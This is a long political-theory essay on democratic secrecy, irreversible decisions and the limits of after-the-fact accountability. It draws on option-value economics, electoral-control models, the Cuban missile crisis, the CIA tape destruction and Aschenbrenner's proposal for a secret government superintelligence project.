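# Irreversible secret decisions and the limits of holding a democracy's leaders to account afterwards

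## Why democracies rely on judging secret acts afterwards

On 6 August 1945 an American aircraft dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Sixteen hours later the White House revealed the weapon's existence to the public and nearly all of Congress. Americans have argued about the decision ever since, but no vote or verdict could undo the bombing. This raises the question of what the power to judge leaders afterwards is worth when their secret acts are irreversible.

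Every democracy lets its officials do some things in secret, because spies, codebreakers, weapons designers and diplomats could hardly work otherwise. Officials are expected to answer for these acts later, once a leak, an inquiry or the opening of an archive has revealed them. After-the-fact accountability means any exposure, judgement, sanction, correction or repair that comes once the act is done. For many secret acts this is a reasonable arrangement. A later government can revoke a secret order or shut down a surveillance programme, but it cannot undo the use of a weapon, and it may have no way to reverse a strategic lead that rivals can never close. Such acts are irreversible, a term that also covers acts that somebody could in principle undo, but only with so much sacrifice or delay that nobody able to do it would.

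### Thompson's dilemma

In *Democratic Secrecy*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1999) explained why asking the public before acting often fails. A democratic government draws its authority from the consent of the governed, and people can consent only to what they know about. But some policies work only while outsiders know nothing of them. If a government publicly debates whether to keep reading an enemy's coded messages, the enemy will learn that it needs to change the code. With such policies, Thompson wrote, "the act of evaluating defeats the policy or undermines the process" (quoted in Chinen, 2009, *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*).

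Thompson named the problem after Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in physics. As a result of this problem, the legal scholar David Pozen explains in *Deep Secrecy* (2010), officials themselves can never be quite sure that their decision would survive publicity, because the only conclusive test is to publish it.

The public has a strong claim to know what officials do in its name. Waldron (2014), in *Accountability*, compares officials to an estate agent acting for a client. Because the agent is doing the client's business, he owes her an account of it in terms she can follow, whether or not she suspects him of anything, and he may not leave her to find out for herself. Waldron concludes that when the people do not know what their rulers are doing, the rulers have failed in a duty. Yet Chinen points out that secrecy can serve consent as well as damage it. Citizens can hardly give informed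 consent if their government has no accurate picture of the world, and a government that reveals its sources soon loses them. The Americans who broke Japan's diplomatic codes before Pearl Harbor, for example, could not tell the public without putting that source at risk.

One reply to the dilemma is that self-preservation is a democracy's most fundamental business. The writer Gabriel Schoenfeld uses this argument to defend the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska, in *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026), thinks the argument sets no firm limit on secrecy. If secrecy may override accountability only when a threat reaches a certain level, officials will lower that level when an unforeseen threat appears, and the next surprise will give them a reason to lower it again. Her British example is the government's veto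 over releasing Cabinet minutes about the Iraq war. Ministers were to use the veto only in exceptional circumstances, and the Information Commissioner complained that requests for such minutes would, by definition, always be exceptional. Mokrosinska accepts that hindsight may vindicate a particular secret act, but she says this gives officials no authority beforehand.

### Approving the rules, judging the acts

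The more usual answer is that citizens approve in advance the rules under which officials may keep secrets, then judge particular acts later, when disclosure no longer does harm. Thompson calls the first part second-order publicity. The government is open about the fact that it keeps secrets, the kinds it keeps and the procedure for keeping them, while the secrets themselves stay hidden. In the United States, for example, a published executive order sets the rules for classifying and declassifying documents, so anyone can read those rules and press to change them without seeing classified documents.

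Mokrosinska's earlier article, *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018), argues from the ordinary authority of law that approving the rules is enough. A statute binds even the people who think it mistaken, because it came from a legitimate source. A policy's authority therefore doesn't depend on a citizen's opinion of its content, so she doesn't need to know the content either. She must know and approve the rules under which officials make policy. A secret policy that stays within those rules can then have the same authority as a public one.

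A citizen who dislikes a public law can at least check that it stays within constitutional limits, but with a secret policy, somebody must check on her behalf or she must check later. Mokrosinska therefore makes such checks a condition of a secret policy's authority. She discusses review by committees of legislators or judges while the secret is still sensitive, and the release of records once they no longer are. She says released records let the public find wrongdoing and hold those responsible to account, but releasing them "offers little opportunity to take remedial measures".

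Pozen likewise counts it as a victory for democracy when the public expressly grants someone the authority to keep certain secrets, provided the official applies the grant faithfully and faces review afterwards. Without that review, the grant is a blanket permission. Later judgement is therefore part of the case for calling secret government democratic.

### Deep and shallow secrets

People can approve in advance only the kinds of secret they can imagine. A secret is shallow if outsiders know that officials are withholding something but not what it is, and deep if they don't know that there is anything to ask about. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew this distinction in 1988 for disputes between private parties, and Pozen reworked it for governments. If the public knows that an agency is withholding photographs of detainee abuse, people can demand them, or at least guess at what they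 show, but they won't think to do either if nobody outside the agency knows that the photographs exist.

Pozen treats a secret's depth as a matter of degree that depends on how many people know it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it. He imagines a plot by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to assassinate a foreign prime minister. If the CIA tells a few lawyers at the Justice Department, the secret becomes shallower even though the public knows no more than before, because lawyers whose job is to enforce the law may well try to stop the plot. Pozen would call the plot a deep secret even if the public learned of it immediately after the killing, because outsiders would have learned of it too late to influence the decision.

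The atomic bomb shows that whether a secret counts as shallow or deep can depend on how it is described. Americans in 1942 knew that their government was developing weapons and would keep the details secret, so the Manhattan Project was a shallow secret if described as a weapons programme. It was a deep one if described as a programme to build a nuclear weapon, because hardly anyone outside it could have anticipated that. The second description seems better for judging consent. Pozen suggests that Americans might have felt differently about declaring war had they known that such weapons could result.

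He also separates secrets about deliberations from secrets about completed acts. A deliberative deep secret hides the existence of a meeting, a memo or a whole decision process. A consummated deep secret hides something officials have already done, such as striking a deal or deploying troops. Hidden deliberation tends to make decisions worse, because nobody outside the circle can supply a missing fact or an objection. When the act is irreversible, the public can still oppose the proposal if someone exposes the deliberation in time. If only the act is exposed, the public faces a fait accompli, an act completed before those entitled to object can respond.

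Second-order publicity is hard to extend to deep secrets. Thompson conceded that for some policies, even general openness about the kind of thing being done would defeat the purpose. Pozen's assassination plot is a fair example, because if the CIA announced that it was considering covert action against some unnamed leader, every leader's bodyguards would go on alert. Mokrosinska limits her defence to shallow secrets for a different reason. She argues that a rule restricting access to information is supposed to guide what citizens do, and a rule they have never heard of cannot guide them, so it has no authority over them. On these two arguments, citizens have not approved deep secrets even indirectly, so democratic control over them depends on what happens once they come out.

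### Five jobs of later accountability

Several different things happen once secret acts come out. Waldron distinguishes an agent's duty to give an account from the client's power to dismiss him or seek recompense, and separates both from the work of a tribunal that measures conduct against a fixed standard. For secret acts of state, it is more useful to divide the response into five jobs: deterring, punishing, correcting, repairing and learning for next time.

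Suppose that Pozen's plot succeeds and that the story breaks a year later. Deterrence has already failed, since it works through what officials expect before they act. Prosecutors can still punish those responsible by bringing charges, and voters can turn out the president. The government can repair some of the harm by apologizing to the country or compensating the family. It can also learn from what happened. A Senate committee laid out the CIA's real assassination plots in a 1975 report, and American presidents have since issued executive orders forbidding assassination. Correcting the act would mean undoing it or its main effects, as distinct from punishing those who did it or compensating those it harmed, and that is impossible because the prime minister is dead.

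Of the five purposes of accountability, only correction requires the act to be reversible, so irreversibility does not by itself make accountability pointless. But the other purposes have their own conditions. Deterrence works only if officials believe that exposure is likely. Punishment requires a court or an electorate with power over the guilty, and repair requires somebody left to receive it. Lessons are useful only if there is a next time, which is far from certain when the act permanently settles who holds power.

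When people say that leaders "will have to answer for it", it matters what they expect that accountability to achieve. Chinen discusses the months before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an example taken from Thompson and the political scientist Amy Gutmann. The American government argued, partly from classified information, that Saddam Hussein was developing weapons of mass destruction and had links to the terrorists who had attacked the United States. People debated these claims vigorously until the invasion "cut short" the argument, and neither claim proved true. Voters and inquiries could still judge the officials responsible, but they could not return the country to where it stood before the invasion.

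### The defence of democratic control over AI

One view about artificial intelligence now relies on the same later judgement. In *The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the United States government will in some form take charge of developing superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans. He expects the core team to work at a secure site under military-grade secrecy, and he prefers this to leaving such power with company executives.

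Aschenbrenner makes what he calls a Burkean argument for trusting the government with advanced AI, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century defender of inherited institutions. He argues that the constitution, the courts, checks and balances, and habits such as generals refusing illegal orders have long restrained the American state, while the special governance structures of AI laboratories "collapsed the first time they were tested". He adds that the American military could already seize power if it wanted to, but existing institutions keep it in check. Miessler's *Podcast Summary* quotes him telling the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that "the American checks and balances have held for over 200 years".

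Aschenbrenner does not set this out as a formal argument, and some of the checks he lists, the disobedient generals above all, would operate during an act and not after it. But insofar as his case rests on institutions that find out later and then respond, it needs something like the following premises:

1. A government that develops superintelligence must keep some of its decisive steps secret, because publicity would help its rivals.
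2. Citizens have approved, through their constitution and laws, the rules under which officials may keep such secrets.
3. The truth about what officials did will eventually emerge.
4. When it emerges, the outcome will still be open.
5. The voters, legislators and courts who would want to correct the outcome will still be able to do so.
6. Officials know all this in advance and restrain themselves accordingly.

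Therefore secret power over AI remains under democratic control, even though the public does not approve each step beforehand.

Aschenbrenner acknowledges some of the difficulties. He notes that Congress and even the Vice President did not know about the Manhattan Project, suggests that the Senate should confirm key officials this time, and admits that hardly anyone has worked out how the checks would operate. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on what a national programme would require, says more bluntly that traditional checks and balances "weren't designed for this". The two-hundred-year record is real evidence, but mostly about acts that later majorities could revisit, and the Manhattan Project, the nearest precedent for what Aschenbrenner has in mind, was kept secret from almost all of Congress.

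The defence extends to irreversible acts only if two of its premises hold: that the outcome is still open when the truth emerges, and that those who would correct it still can. Both are hard to reconcile with what Aschenbrenner expects of the technology. In a companion chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he relies on "mechanisms of error correction", which work only if errors can still be corrected. Yet the same chapter holds that a lead of only months could be a decisive strategic advantage, enough to prevail over all rivals whatever they do. He foresees only "a limited window before someone ahead will have irreversibly pulled away".

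The other premise is no stronger. Aschenbrenner writes that superintelligence will give whoever wields it the power to crush dissent and "lock in their grand plan for humanity". A locked-in state of affairs resists change for a very long time. He worries mainly about a foreign dictator with robotic soldiers and police who obey one leader perfectly, but such an army would have no generals to refuse an illegal order, whichever country built it.

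## What makes a decision irreversible, and why majority rule depends on reversal

Repealing a law does not undo what people did under it. German legal and political theorists call a decision revisable if a later majority may change the rule, and reversible if the change would also bring back the earlier state of affairs, or something about as good. Andrae (2017), in *Rationalität, Demokratie und Reversibilität*, gives nuclear power as an example. A country can vote to close its reactors and switch to renewable energy, but it will still have to guard the waste for ten thousand years.

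Andrae calls an act de facto irreversible when only a prohibitive cost prevents undoing it. He considers a cost prohibitive only if a whole society is unwilling to pay it even though it would prefer the alternative. Taking down the Palace of the Republic, the old East German parliament building in Berlin, cost more than 100 million euros, but Andrae doesn't count such buildings as irreversible because Germany was willing to pay.

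### Kinds and degrees

Death is the plainest case of physical irreversibility, which is why Andrae puts war at the extreme. Other physical damage is less final. A farmer who clears an ancient forest cannot get it back, but a secondary forest that looks the same and differs only in its ecology may grow in its place, according to *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD manual on cost-benefit analysis. A city that demolishes a historic railway station can rebuild it to the old plans, and most travellers would probably accept the replacement.

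Knowledge is hard to reverse because nobody can un-invent a method that enough people know. A method known to only a handful of engineers, though, may be lost when they retire. In the 2000s, American weapons laboratories had to relearn how to make a warhead material code-named Fogbank, because they had kept few records and most of the people who made it in the 1980s had left. They still knew it could be made, which is the part of an invention people are least likely to forget. After Hiroshima, physicists everywhere knew that an atomic bomb would work.

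Sometimes a government could easily reverse a decision but would gain little by doing so, because rivals have already reacted. In 1970 the United States began to field missiles that each carried several separately aimed warheads, and the Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s. The United States could still have gone back to single warheads, but that would not have removed any of the Soviet multiple-warhead missiles. This strategic irreversibility is weaker where rivals can agree to go back together, which usually requires each to be able to check on the other.

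Other decisions are politically hard to reverse because they create groups of people who will defend them. Andrae takes two examples from a 1989 article by the economists Torsten Persson and Lars Svensson: Margaret Thatcher's reforms in Britain and the settlement policy of Israel's Likud governments. Every family that moves into a settlement has a reason to vote against giving it up, so the policy becomes harder to reverse as more families move in. Israel removed about 8,000 settlers from Gaza in 2005, against fierce resistance. No Israeli government has tried to move the several hundred thousand who live in the West Bank.

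Finally, reversal needs a procedure and somebody entitled to use it. Hohnerlein (2024), in *Democratic Revisability and the Legitimacy of Constitutional Entrenchments*, describes how constitutions make reversal harder in steps. A simple majority can usually repeal an ordinary law. Amending the constitution may take a supermajority, a referendum or the consent of the regions. Germany's "eternity clause" forbids amendments that affect certain basic principles, so on the usual reading nobody can lawfully remove them while the present constitution lasts. Acts that disable the voters, legislators or courts are an extreme form of this institutional irreversibility.

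A single act can be irreversible in several of these ways, and governments sometimes want it to be. When the president of the European Central Bank declared in 2012 that the euro was irreversible, he was making a promise as well as a prediction. Andrae points out that whoever makes such a promise permanently narrows the choices of everyone who comes later, perhaps deliberately.

### The value of waiting

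In the 1970s economists worked out what a decision-maker gives up by making an irreversible choice too early. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, concluded that such choices generally call for "some restriction of the activity", and Claude Henry published a closely related result the same year. In the standard example, a landowner can either preserve a piece of land or develop it. She can preserve it this year and still develop it next year, but she can't undo the development. If she expects to learn something useful in the meantime, preserving the land has an extra value that a simple comparison of average benefits leaves out. Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value.

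Suppose a government is considering an act that is equally likely to turn out to be worth +100 or −60. It can act now, or it can wait a year to find out which and act only if the value is positive. Waiting would reduce the gain from 100 to 80.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act now, with no way back | ½ × 100 − ½ × 60 | 20 |
| Wait, then act only on good news | ½ × 80 + ½ × 0 | 40 |
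| Act now, able to undo a bad result at a total loss of 10 | ½ × 100 − ½ × 10 | 45 |
| Wait, with a 30 per cent chance that a rival moves first at a cost of 100 | 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 100 | −2 |

If the act cannot be undone, waiting is worth twice as much as acting. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If B is what the act would pay next year and not acting pays zero, the value of learning is

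E[max(B, 0)] − max(E[B], 0)

where E stands for the average over the possible outcomes. The left-hand term is the average result for somebody who learns first and then picks the better option. The right-hand term is the best that somebody can do who has to choose on averages alone. In the example B is 80 or −60, so the terms are 40 and 10, and the news is worth 30. Delay by itself costs 10, because acting blindly next year is worth 10 and acting blindly now is worth 20. That leaves waiting 20 ahead.

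In this model, the value of learning is never negative, because anyone who receives new information can ignore it. Fisher stresses that even a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk should count this value.

The third row of the table shows why degrees of irreversibility matter. If the government can undo enough of a bad result to lose only 10, it does better to act at once and correct any mistake. Acting at once and waiting do equally well when the government loses 20 from a bad result. Above that figure, the case for waiting grows steadily, so there is no sharp line at which a decision becomes irreversible and has to be judged differently.

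All this assumes that waiting brings new information. According to the OECD chapter, delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. Waiting is also worth much less when the information is unreliable. If the year's evidence points the right way only three times in four, and a mistaken act still means a loss of 60, the value of waiting falls from 40 to 22.5, barely more than that of acting now. Officials who deliberate in secret, where outsiders cannot correct them, may wait a year and learn little.

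The effect may also be small in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues (2002), who found that uncertainty about the forests' value did justify conserving more of them. But this uncertainty mattered considerably less than more ordinary questions, such as how to count the benefits the forests bring to the rest of the world. A government that has badly misjudged what its act is worth can't correct that mistake by allowing properly for irreversibility.

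### When a rival may move first

The fourth row of the table gives the strongest argument against a government always waiting. If there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival moves first during the year, and the government would lose 100 if that happened, waiting is worth −2 and acting now is worth 20. Officials in a race can therefore accept everything Arrow and Fisher proved and still act immediately.

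The strength of this reply depends on two numbers that outsiders usually cannot check. One is the chance of being beaten. Waiting and acting are equally good when that chance is one in seven (about 14 per cent), so the decision can depend on whether an intelligence estimate is 10 per cent or 20. Officials who already want to act have a motive to prefer the higher figure, and in a secret programme few people can challenge it.

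The other is how far acting first would reduce the danger. In the table, the rival's move lowers only the value of waiting, which assumes that acting now would prevent it. If the rival would be just as likely to move anyway, and its move would still mean a loss of 100, then acting now is worth 20 − 30, or −10, and waiting is again the better choice. Moving first does sometimes forestall a rival, but somebody has to show that in each case. Two governments may also make the same calculation about each other, and then each rushes because it expects the other to.

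So the economists' argument supports a presumption in favour of waiting, which a real and preventable danger can override. The argument also assumes that the decision-maker is one person who will still be there next year to use what she has learned. A democratic government may have lost an election by then. The options it preserved would pass to its successor, so a government that dislikes what its successor would do with them has a reason to destroy them.

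### Why outvoted minorities comply

Elections work only if the losers accept the result. Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses* reports that the political scientist Adam Przeworski thinks they do so mainly out of self-interest. The rules are predictable, and everyone knows there will be another election in a few years that today's losers may win, so they often do better to accept defeat than to fight the system. Juan Linz made a similar point in *Democracy's Time Constraints* (1998), describing democracy as government *pro tempore*, or for the time being.

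Many legal theorists add a moral argument to this practical one. People disagree about what the law should be, and a majority vote is a fair way to settle this because it gives each person's vote the same weight. But it is fair to the minority only if the minority has an equal chance of becoming the majority, a condition that Hohnerlein takes from the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen. He also borrows Jürgen Habermas's description of a democratic decision as a "caesura in an ongoing discussion". From these ideas he derives the principle of democratic reversibility, that a majority should always be able to change what earlier majorities decided.

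Hohnerlein writes about reversing legal norms, which Andrae would call revisability. Amery, another German writer, also bases the authority of statutes on the power to change them, and he treats revisability and reversibility in separate parts of his book. The distinction matters because a minority that wins the next election may be able to change the law but not its consequences. Przeworski wrote that in a democracy "nothing is decided definitively". Andrae replies that this is meaningful only if the consequences of decisions can be reversed as well as the decisions themselves.

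In 1984 the political scientists Bernd Guggenberger and Claus Offe edited a book, *An den Grenzen der Mehrheitsdemokratie* ("At the Limits of Majority Democracy"), that brought this problem into West German politics. The country was arguing about nuclear power and about new American nuclear missiles, whose deployment the parliament had approved in November 1983 after very large protests. Zürn (2013), in *„Critical Citizens“ oder „Critical Decisions“*, notes that Guggenberger and Offe discussed the limits of majority decisions chiefly in connection with irreversibility. Offe wrote that radioactive waste would shape the lives of future generations for thousands of years, like a fact of nature, and he put decisions about war and armaments in a similar class. Opponents of nuclear power would inherit the waste even if they won the next election, so they lacked one of the usual reasons for accepting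 defeat.

The two West German examples turned out differently. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to destroy the missiles and had done so by 1991. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 but still has the waste. So at the time even well-informed critics could not reliably tell which decision would prove reversible. Opponents of the missiles might fairly answer that they had feared a nuclear war, which no later treaty could have reversed. On that view, the deployment itself was reversible but risked an irreversible result, which the country was lucky to avoid.

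### Two objections

Taken literally, a rule that majorities may decide only what later majorities can reverse would stop them from deciding anything. Every budget spends money that somebody could have used elsewhere, and a child who attends a bad school for six years does not get those years back. Andrae's definition partly meets this objection, because it requires only that a later majority can reach a state of equal value, not an identical one. A rebuilt station would pass that test. But people will disagree about what counts as equal value, and those who have lost most will often deny that anything does.

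In Przeworski's terms, the losers' reason to stay in a democracy depends on everything they might still win. A minority that fails to stop a motorway can still hope to win next year's argument about schools or taxes, so it has good reason to stay even though the motorway is permanent. It loses that reason only when a decision is both hard to reverse and large enough to settle many later questions. Few decisions meet both conditions, but starting a nuclear war would, as would giving somebody a permanent hold on power.

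The other objection is that failing to act can be just as irreversible. The OECD chapter finds that a government cannot recover the money it spends on cutting emissions if the danger of climate change turns out to be small, or reverse the warming if it waits and the danger turns out to be large. Zürn asks whether an American majority decision not to cut emissions is still democratic if it causes people on Pacific islands to lose their homes permanently. He also suspects that a majority that benefits from present arrangements blocks necessary change on several long-term problems, including public debt, at the expense of minorities and future generations.

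Inaction therefore deserves no special protection. An outvoted minority that wanted to act can be left as helpless as one that wanted to prevent an act, and a rule forbidding all irreversible acts would protect only the second group. In the race with a rival, too, a government that waits may lose something for good.

### More consent for less reversible acts

If rule by a bare majority is justified partly because decisions can be reversed, it seems natural to require wider agreement for decisions that are harder to reverse. A parliament might need 51 per cent to change a tax and two-thirds to do something that its successors can't undo. Democracies already take some collective decisions by rules other than majority, as Bobbio (1981) observes in *Die Mehrheitsregel*.

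Hohnerlein cautions that a supermajority rule favours the status quo because it lets a minority block any departure from it. This is tolerable if the change can wait, but if delay is itself irreversible, the minority makes the final decision. Zippelius (1987), in *Zur Rechtfertigung des Mehrheitsprinzips in der Demokratie*, recalls that the old Polish parliament required unanimity, which allowed any single member to veto its decisions, with destructive results.

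After the West German protests, Zippelius asked whether a majority vote should still bind people who believe that it brings war closer. He defended the majority's right to decide, partly because no group can prove that its judgement on such questions is superior, so everyone's must count equally. That argument still holds when a decision is irreversible. He also valued public debate as a process of trial and error in which many people take part and mistakes come to light, and he described the decisions it produces as revisable. Errors in an irreversible decision cannot be corrected afterwards, so debate has to contribute before the decision is made.

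Offe himself did not want to abandon majority rule. In a review of Offe's *Herausforderungen der Demokratie*, Chaloupek (2004) lists the changes Offe suggested, including federal procedures, more proportional representation and votes on whether a question should go to a vote at all. Chaloupek finds the last of these vague and not very convincing. It is hard to see how such votes would help, since people who disagree about missiles will probably also disagree about whether to vote on them.

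A more modest demand avoids most of these difficulties. The harder a decision will be to reverse, the more people should hear the case and be able to answer it before anyone decides. Unlike a supermajority rule, this doesn't favour the status quo, because those who want to act and those who want to wait are both heard. It takes time, so a real race with a rival counts against it, just as it counts against waiting. Officials can also look for a version of the act that is easier to undo. In the numerical example, reducing the loss in the bad case from 60 to 10 raised the value of acting now from 20 to 45, more than the value of waiting.

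Secret irreversible acts fail even this modest demand. The outvoted opponents of nuclear power had at least heard the arguments, voted and lost. People who learn of a secret act only after it is complete had no chance to do this, and if the act is irreversible, they cannot make up for it at the next election. An angry electorate can change the secrecy rules that Mokrosinska wants citizens to approve, but it cannot undo the irreversible acts that officials carried out under the old rules.

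## How the prospect of exposure restrains officials, and when it does not

Accountability after the fact can prevent an irreversible act if the officials considering it expect to be judged for it. A minister who foresees an inquiry in five years may reject a plan today. This is the best reply to the objection that such accountability comes too late.

The political scientist Carl Friedrich, in *Man and His Government* (1963), called this the rule of anticipated reactions. People tend to work out what someone who can reward or punish them wants, and adjust their conduct without waiting for an order. This kind of power is hard to see. A parliament that never rejects a government's plans may be weak, or ministers may be so wary of it that they bring only plans it will accept. A lecture on the American presidency from MIT OpenCourseWare raises the same difficulty about vetoes, and treats a match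 between policy and a president's wishes as only circumstantial evidence of influence. Secret acts are even harder to study, because an official who thinks of a plan and drops it may leave no trace of having done so.

### What voters can threaten

*Incumbent performance and electoral control* (Ferejohn, 1986) models how this threat works in elections. In the model, voters ignore campaign promises and judge an officeholder only by results. The officeholder sees how favourable conditions are, then decides how much effort to make. Voters see only the result, which is conditions multiplied by effort, and re-elect him if it reaches a level they fixed in advance.

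Suppose the result an officeholder achieves is his effort multiplied by conditions, which are equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and keeping office is worth 0.8 units of effort to him. In Ferejohn's solution, voters demand a result of 0.4. If conditions are 0.8, he can meet this with an effort of 0.5, which is worth making. If conditions are 0.4, he would need an effort of 1, which is more than the office is worth, so he makes none and accepts defeat. The threat of dismissal motivates him only when conditions are at least 0.5, which is half the time.

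Voters have more control when office is more valuable, and less when officials care little about the future. They also have less control in a two-party system, because a defeated party that expects to return to office soon loses less. Gieczewski and Li (2023) showed that voters can do better than Ferejohn thought by making strict demands early and relaxing them over time. In a model by Acharya, Lipnowski and Ramos, first-term politicians are among the hardest-working, and effort tends to fall the longer a politician serves. If that is right, even well-designed incentives leave voters with less control over experienced leaders.

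A secret act can escape this control altogether. In Ferejohn's model, voters cannot see what the officeholder does, but they feel the result before they vote. An officeholder cannot lose votes over a secret act if it has no effect before the next election that anyone can trace to him.

Fearon (1999), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, defines an accountable person as someone who is supposed to act on another's behalf and whom the other can reward or punish for it. The duty Waldron describes, to give an account, does not depend on any sanction, but without one it restrains only officials who take it seriously.

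Fearon also distinguishes two uses of the vote, sanctioning poor performance and selecting good leaders, which can conflict. Voters who look ahead will choose the candidate they expect to govern better, so a capable leader with a guilty secret may reasonably doubt that they would vote him out over it. The threat of a sanction can deter an official's first irreversible act, but voters can screen out a reckless leader before such an act only if he has already shown his recklessness in something smaller.

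Scholars disagree about how well this works in practice. Ferejohn cites evidence that voters punish governments for a bad economy and that officeholders plan accordingly. *Linkages of Electoral Accountability*, a review of the empirical studies, finds that the positive results are weaker than they appear and that more recent results are increasingly conditional or negative. Those studies include work on how people vote in response to the economy, which they experience directly. There is little reason to expect the threat of punishment by voters to be stronger for acts they cannot see.

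### A condition for restraint

Officials also fear prosecution and disgrace, so it is useful to write the condition in a form that covers any sanction. An official who responds only to the threat will hold back if

G < p × 0.9ᵗ × c × S

Here G is what the official gains from the act, p is the probability that the act becomes public, t is the delay in years, c is the chance that those who would punish him still can, and S is the size of the sanction. The 0.9 means that each further year of delay reduces the weight he gives to the sanction by 10 per cent.

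Suppose the gain is 100, the sanction is 1,000 and the probability of exposure is one half.

| Delay | Chance that the punishers can still act | Expected sanction | What the official does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1 | 174 | Holds back |
| 20 years | 1 | 61 | Goes ahead |
| 10 years | 0.5 | 87 | Goes ahead |

The sanction is ten times the gain in every row, but it deters the official in only one. If the punishers are certain to be able to act, he goes ahead once the delay exceeds about fifteen years. With a ten-year delay, he goes ahead if the chance that they can act is below about 57 per cent. Because the factors multiply, a severe sanction achieves little when any other factor is close to zero.

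An official has more to fear when he doesn't know when the truth will come out. If exposure is equally likely in each of the next twenty years, and the overall probability of exposure is still one half, the expected sanction is about 198. This is higher than the 174 for a fixed ten-year delay, even though the average delay is slightly longer, because early exposure weighs heavily with him. A journalist who might publish at any time therefore deters him more than an archive that opens on a fixed date, even if the average delay is the same.

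Many officials also have consciences and would refuse to do some things they could get away with. That restraint is valuable, but it doesn't depend on later accountability. It is harder to tell whether officials who are otherwise willing to act consider the risk of later exposure.

### The missile crisis

In October 1962 American officials discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and spent nearly a week deciding in secret how to respond. Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962) reproduces a government lawyer's notes of the discussion on 19 October. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wanted an air strike, partly because it meant "confronting the world with a fait accompli". Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, replied that a strike would be very difficult for the president "with all the memory of Pearl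 Harbor", the Japanese surprise attack of 1941. He worried about what it would mean for the country "in whatever world there would be afterward", and said that thousands of Cubans would die without warning.

Another account of that day makes Kennedy sound less firm. According to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 19*, General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the other heads of the American armed forces that Kennedy had wanted to attack first and consult the other American republics afterwards. Taylor also reported Kennedy's warning about "another Pearl Harbor", but then asked whether the chiefs would accept a 24-hour delay to inform allies. On this account, the fear of later judgement might have led only to a day's notice for allies.

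By the time the advisers put the choice to the president, Robert Kennedy had come to oppose the strike. According to Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, he called it "a Pearl Harbor type of attack" and said it could lead to general nuclear war. A State Department record shows that the CIA director also advised against a surprise attack, while Taylor still wanted to strike without warning. The president chose a naval blockade, which left both sides room to turn back.

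Kennedy was clearly thinking about how others would judge an air strike. But he also feared nuclear war, so nobody can tell how much difference the comparison with Pearl Harbor made. And nobody could have hidden a strike of several hundred sorties, so exposure was certain and immediate, which is the easiest case for deterrence. The episode is therefore only weak evidence that officials are deterred by a judgement that may come in twenty years or never.

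The end of the crisis does provide evidence about a more distant judgement. This time, fear of exposure led Kennedy to conceal his private assurance to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, the president kept this secret so that the public and America's allies would not see it as a concession to blackmail.

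When the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, put the understanding in a letter, Robert Kennedy gave it back. In Dobrynin's report to Moscow, also published by the National Security Archive, Kennedy says such a document might one day become public and do "irreparable harm to my political career". Kennedy's own *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General* (1962) records him telling Dobrynin there could never be "any kind of a deal" over the Turkish bases. A former aide to the president publicly confirmed the bargain in 1989, more than twenty years after Robert Kennedy's death.

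### Legal cover and destroyed tapes

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons and used methods such as waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel that he is drowning. The CIA inspector general's *Special Review* of the programme (2004) found that these methods contradicted the American government's public statements on human rights. Some officers expected to answer for using them. emptywheel's *Working Thread* (2009), a blogger's notes on the review, quotes one who feared ending up on a "wanted list" for war crimes. Another predicted, "Ten years from now we're going to be sorry we're doing this", but still supported the programme, saying that "it has to be done".

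The agency also sought legal protection. In August 2002 it obtained a written opinion from the Justice Department that its methods were lawful. ABC News reported in *CIA Used Power Drills, Guns, Threats Against Children* that the attorney general, John Ashcroft, had approved the extensive use of waterboarding. A prosecutor would struggle to convict an interrogator who had relied on such advice in good faith, so the opinion made punishment less likely without stopping the use of these methods. According to a CIA letter of July 2004, the inspector general himself recommended that the agency's lawyers request a current opinion.

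Legal cover did restrain some officers, because it came with limits. Officers who wanted to douse prisoners with water in 2003 asked headquarters for permission, and headquarters replied with rules about bedding and room temperature. Others ignored the limits. The inspector general found that interrogators had waterboarded one prisoner 183 times in a month, and that officers had staged mock executions without approval. In one, guards led a prisoner past a colleague who lay motionless on the ground, dressed as a detainee, as if he had just been shot.

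The CIA had filmed some of the interrogations. In November 2005, days after the *Washington Post* revealed the secret prisons, the head of the agency's clandestine service, Jose Rodriguez, ordered his staff to destroy 92 tapes. An internal email records his view that the trouble from destroying them would be nothing compared with the trouble if the public ever saw them. He compared two sanctions and chose the smaller, much as the formula assumes, but he did so by preventing exposure.

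Destroying the tapes worked as a way to avoid punishment, since a special prosecutor brought no charges over them, but it was less successful as concealment. When the *New York Times* reported the destruction in 2007, the Senate Intelligence Committee began examining what the tapes had shown, and its inquiry eventually led to a highly critical report on the whole programme.

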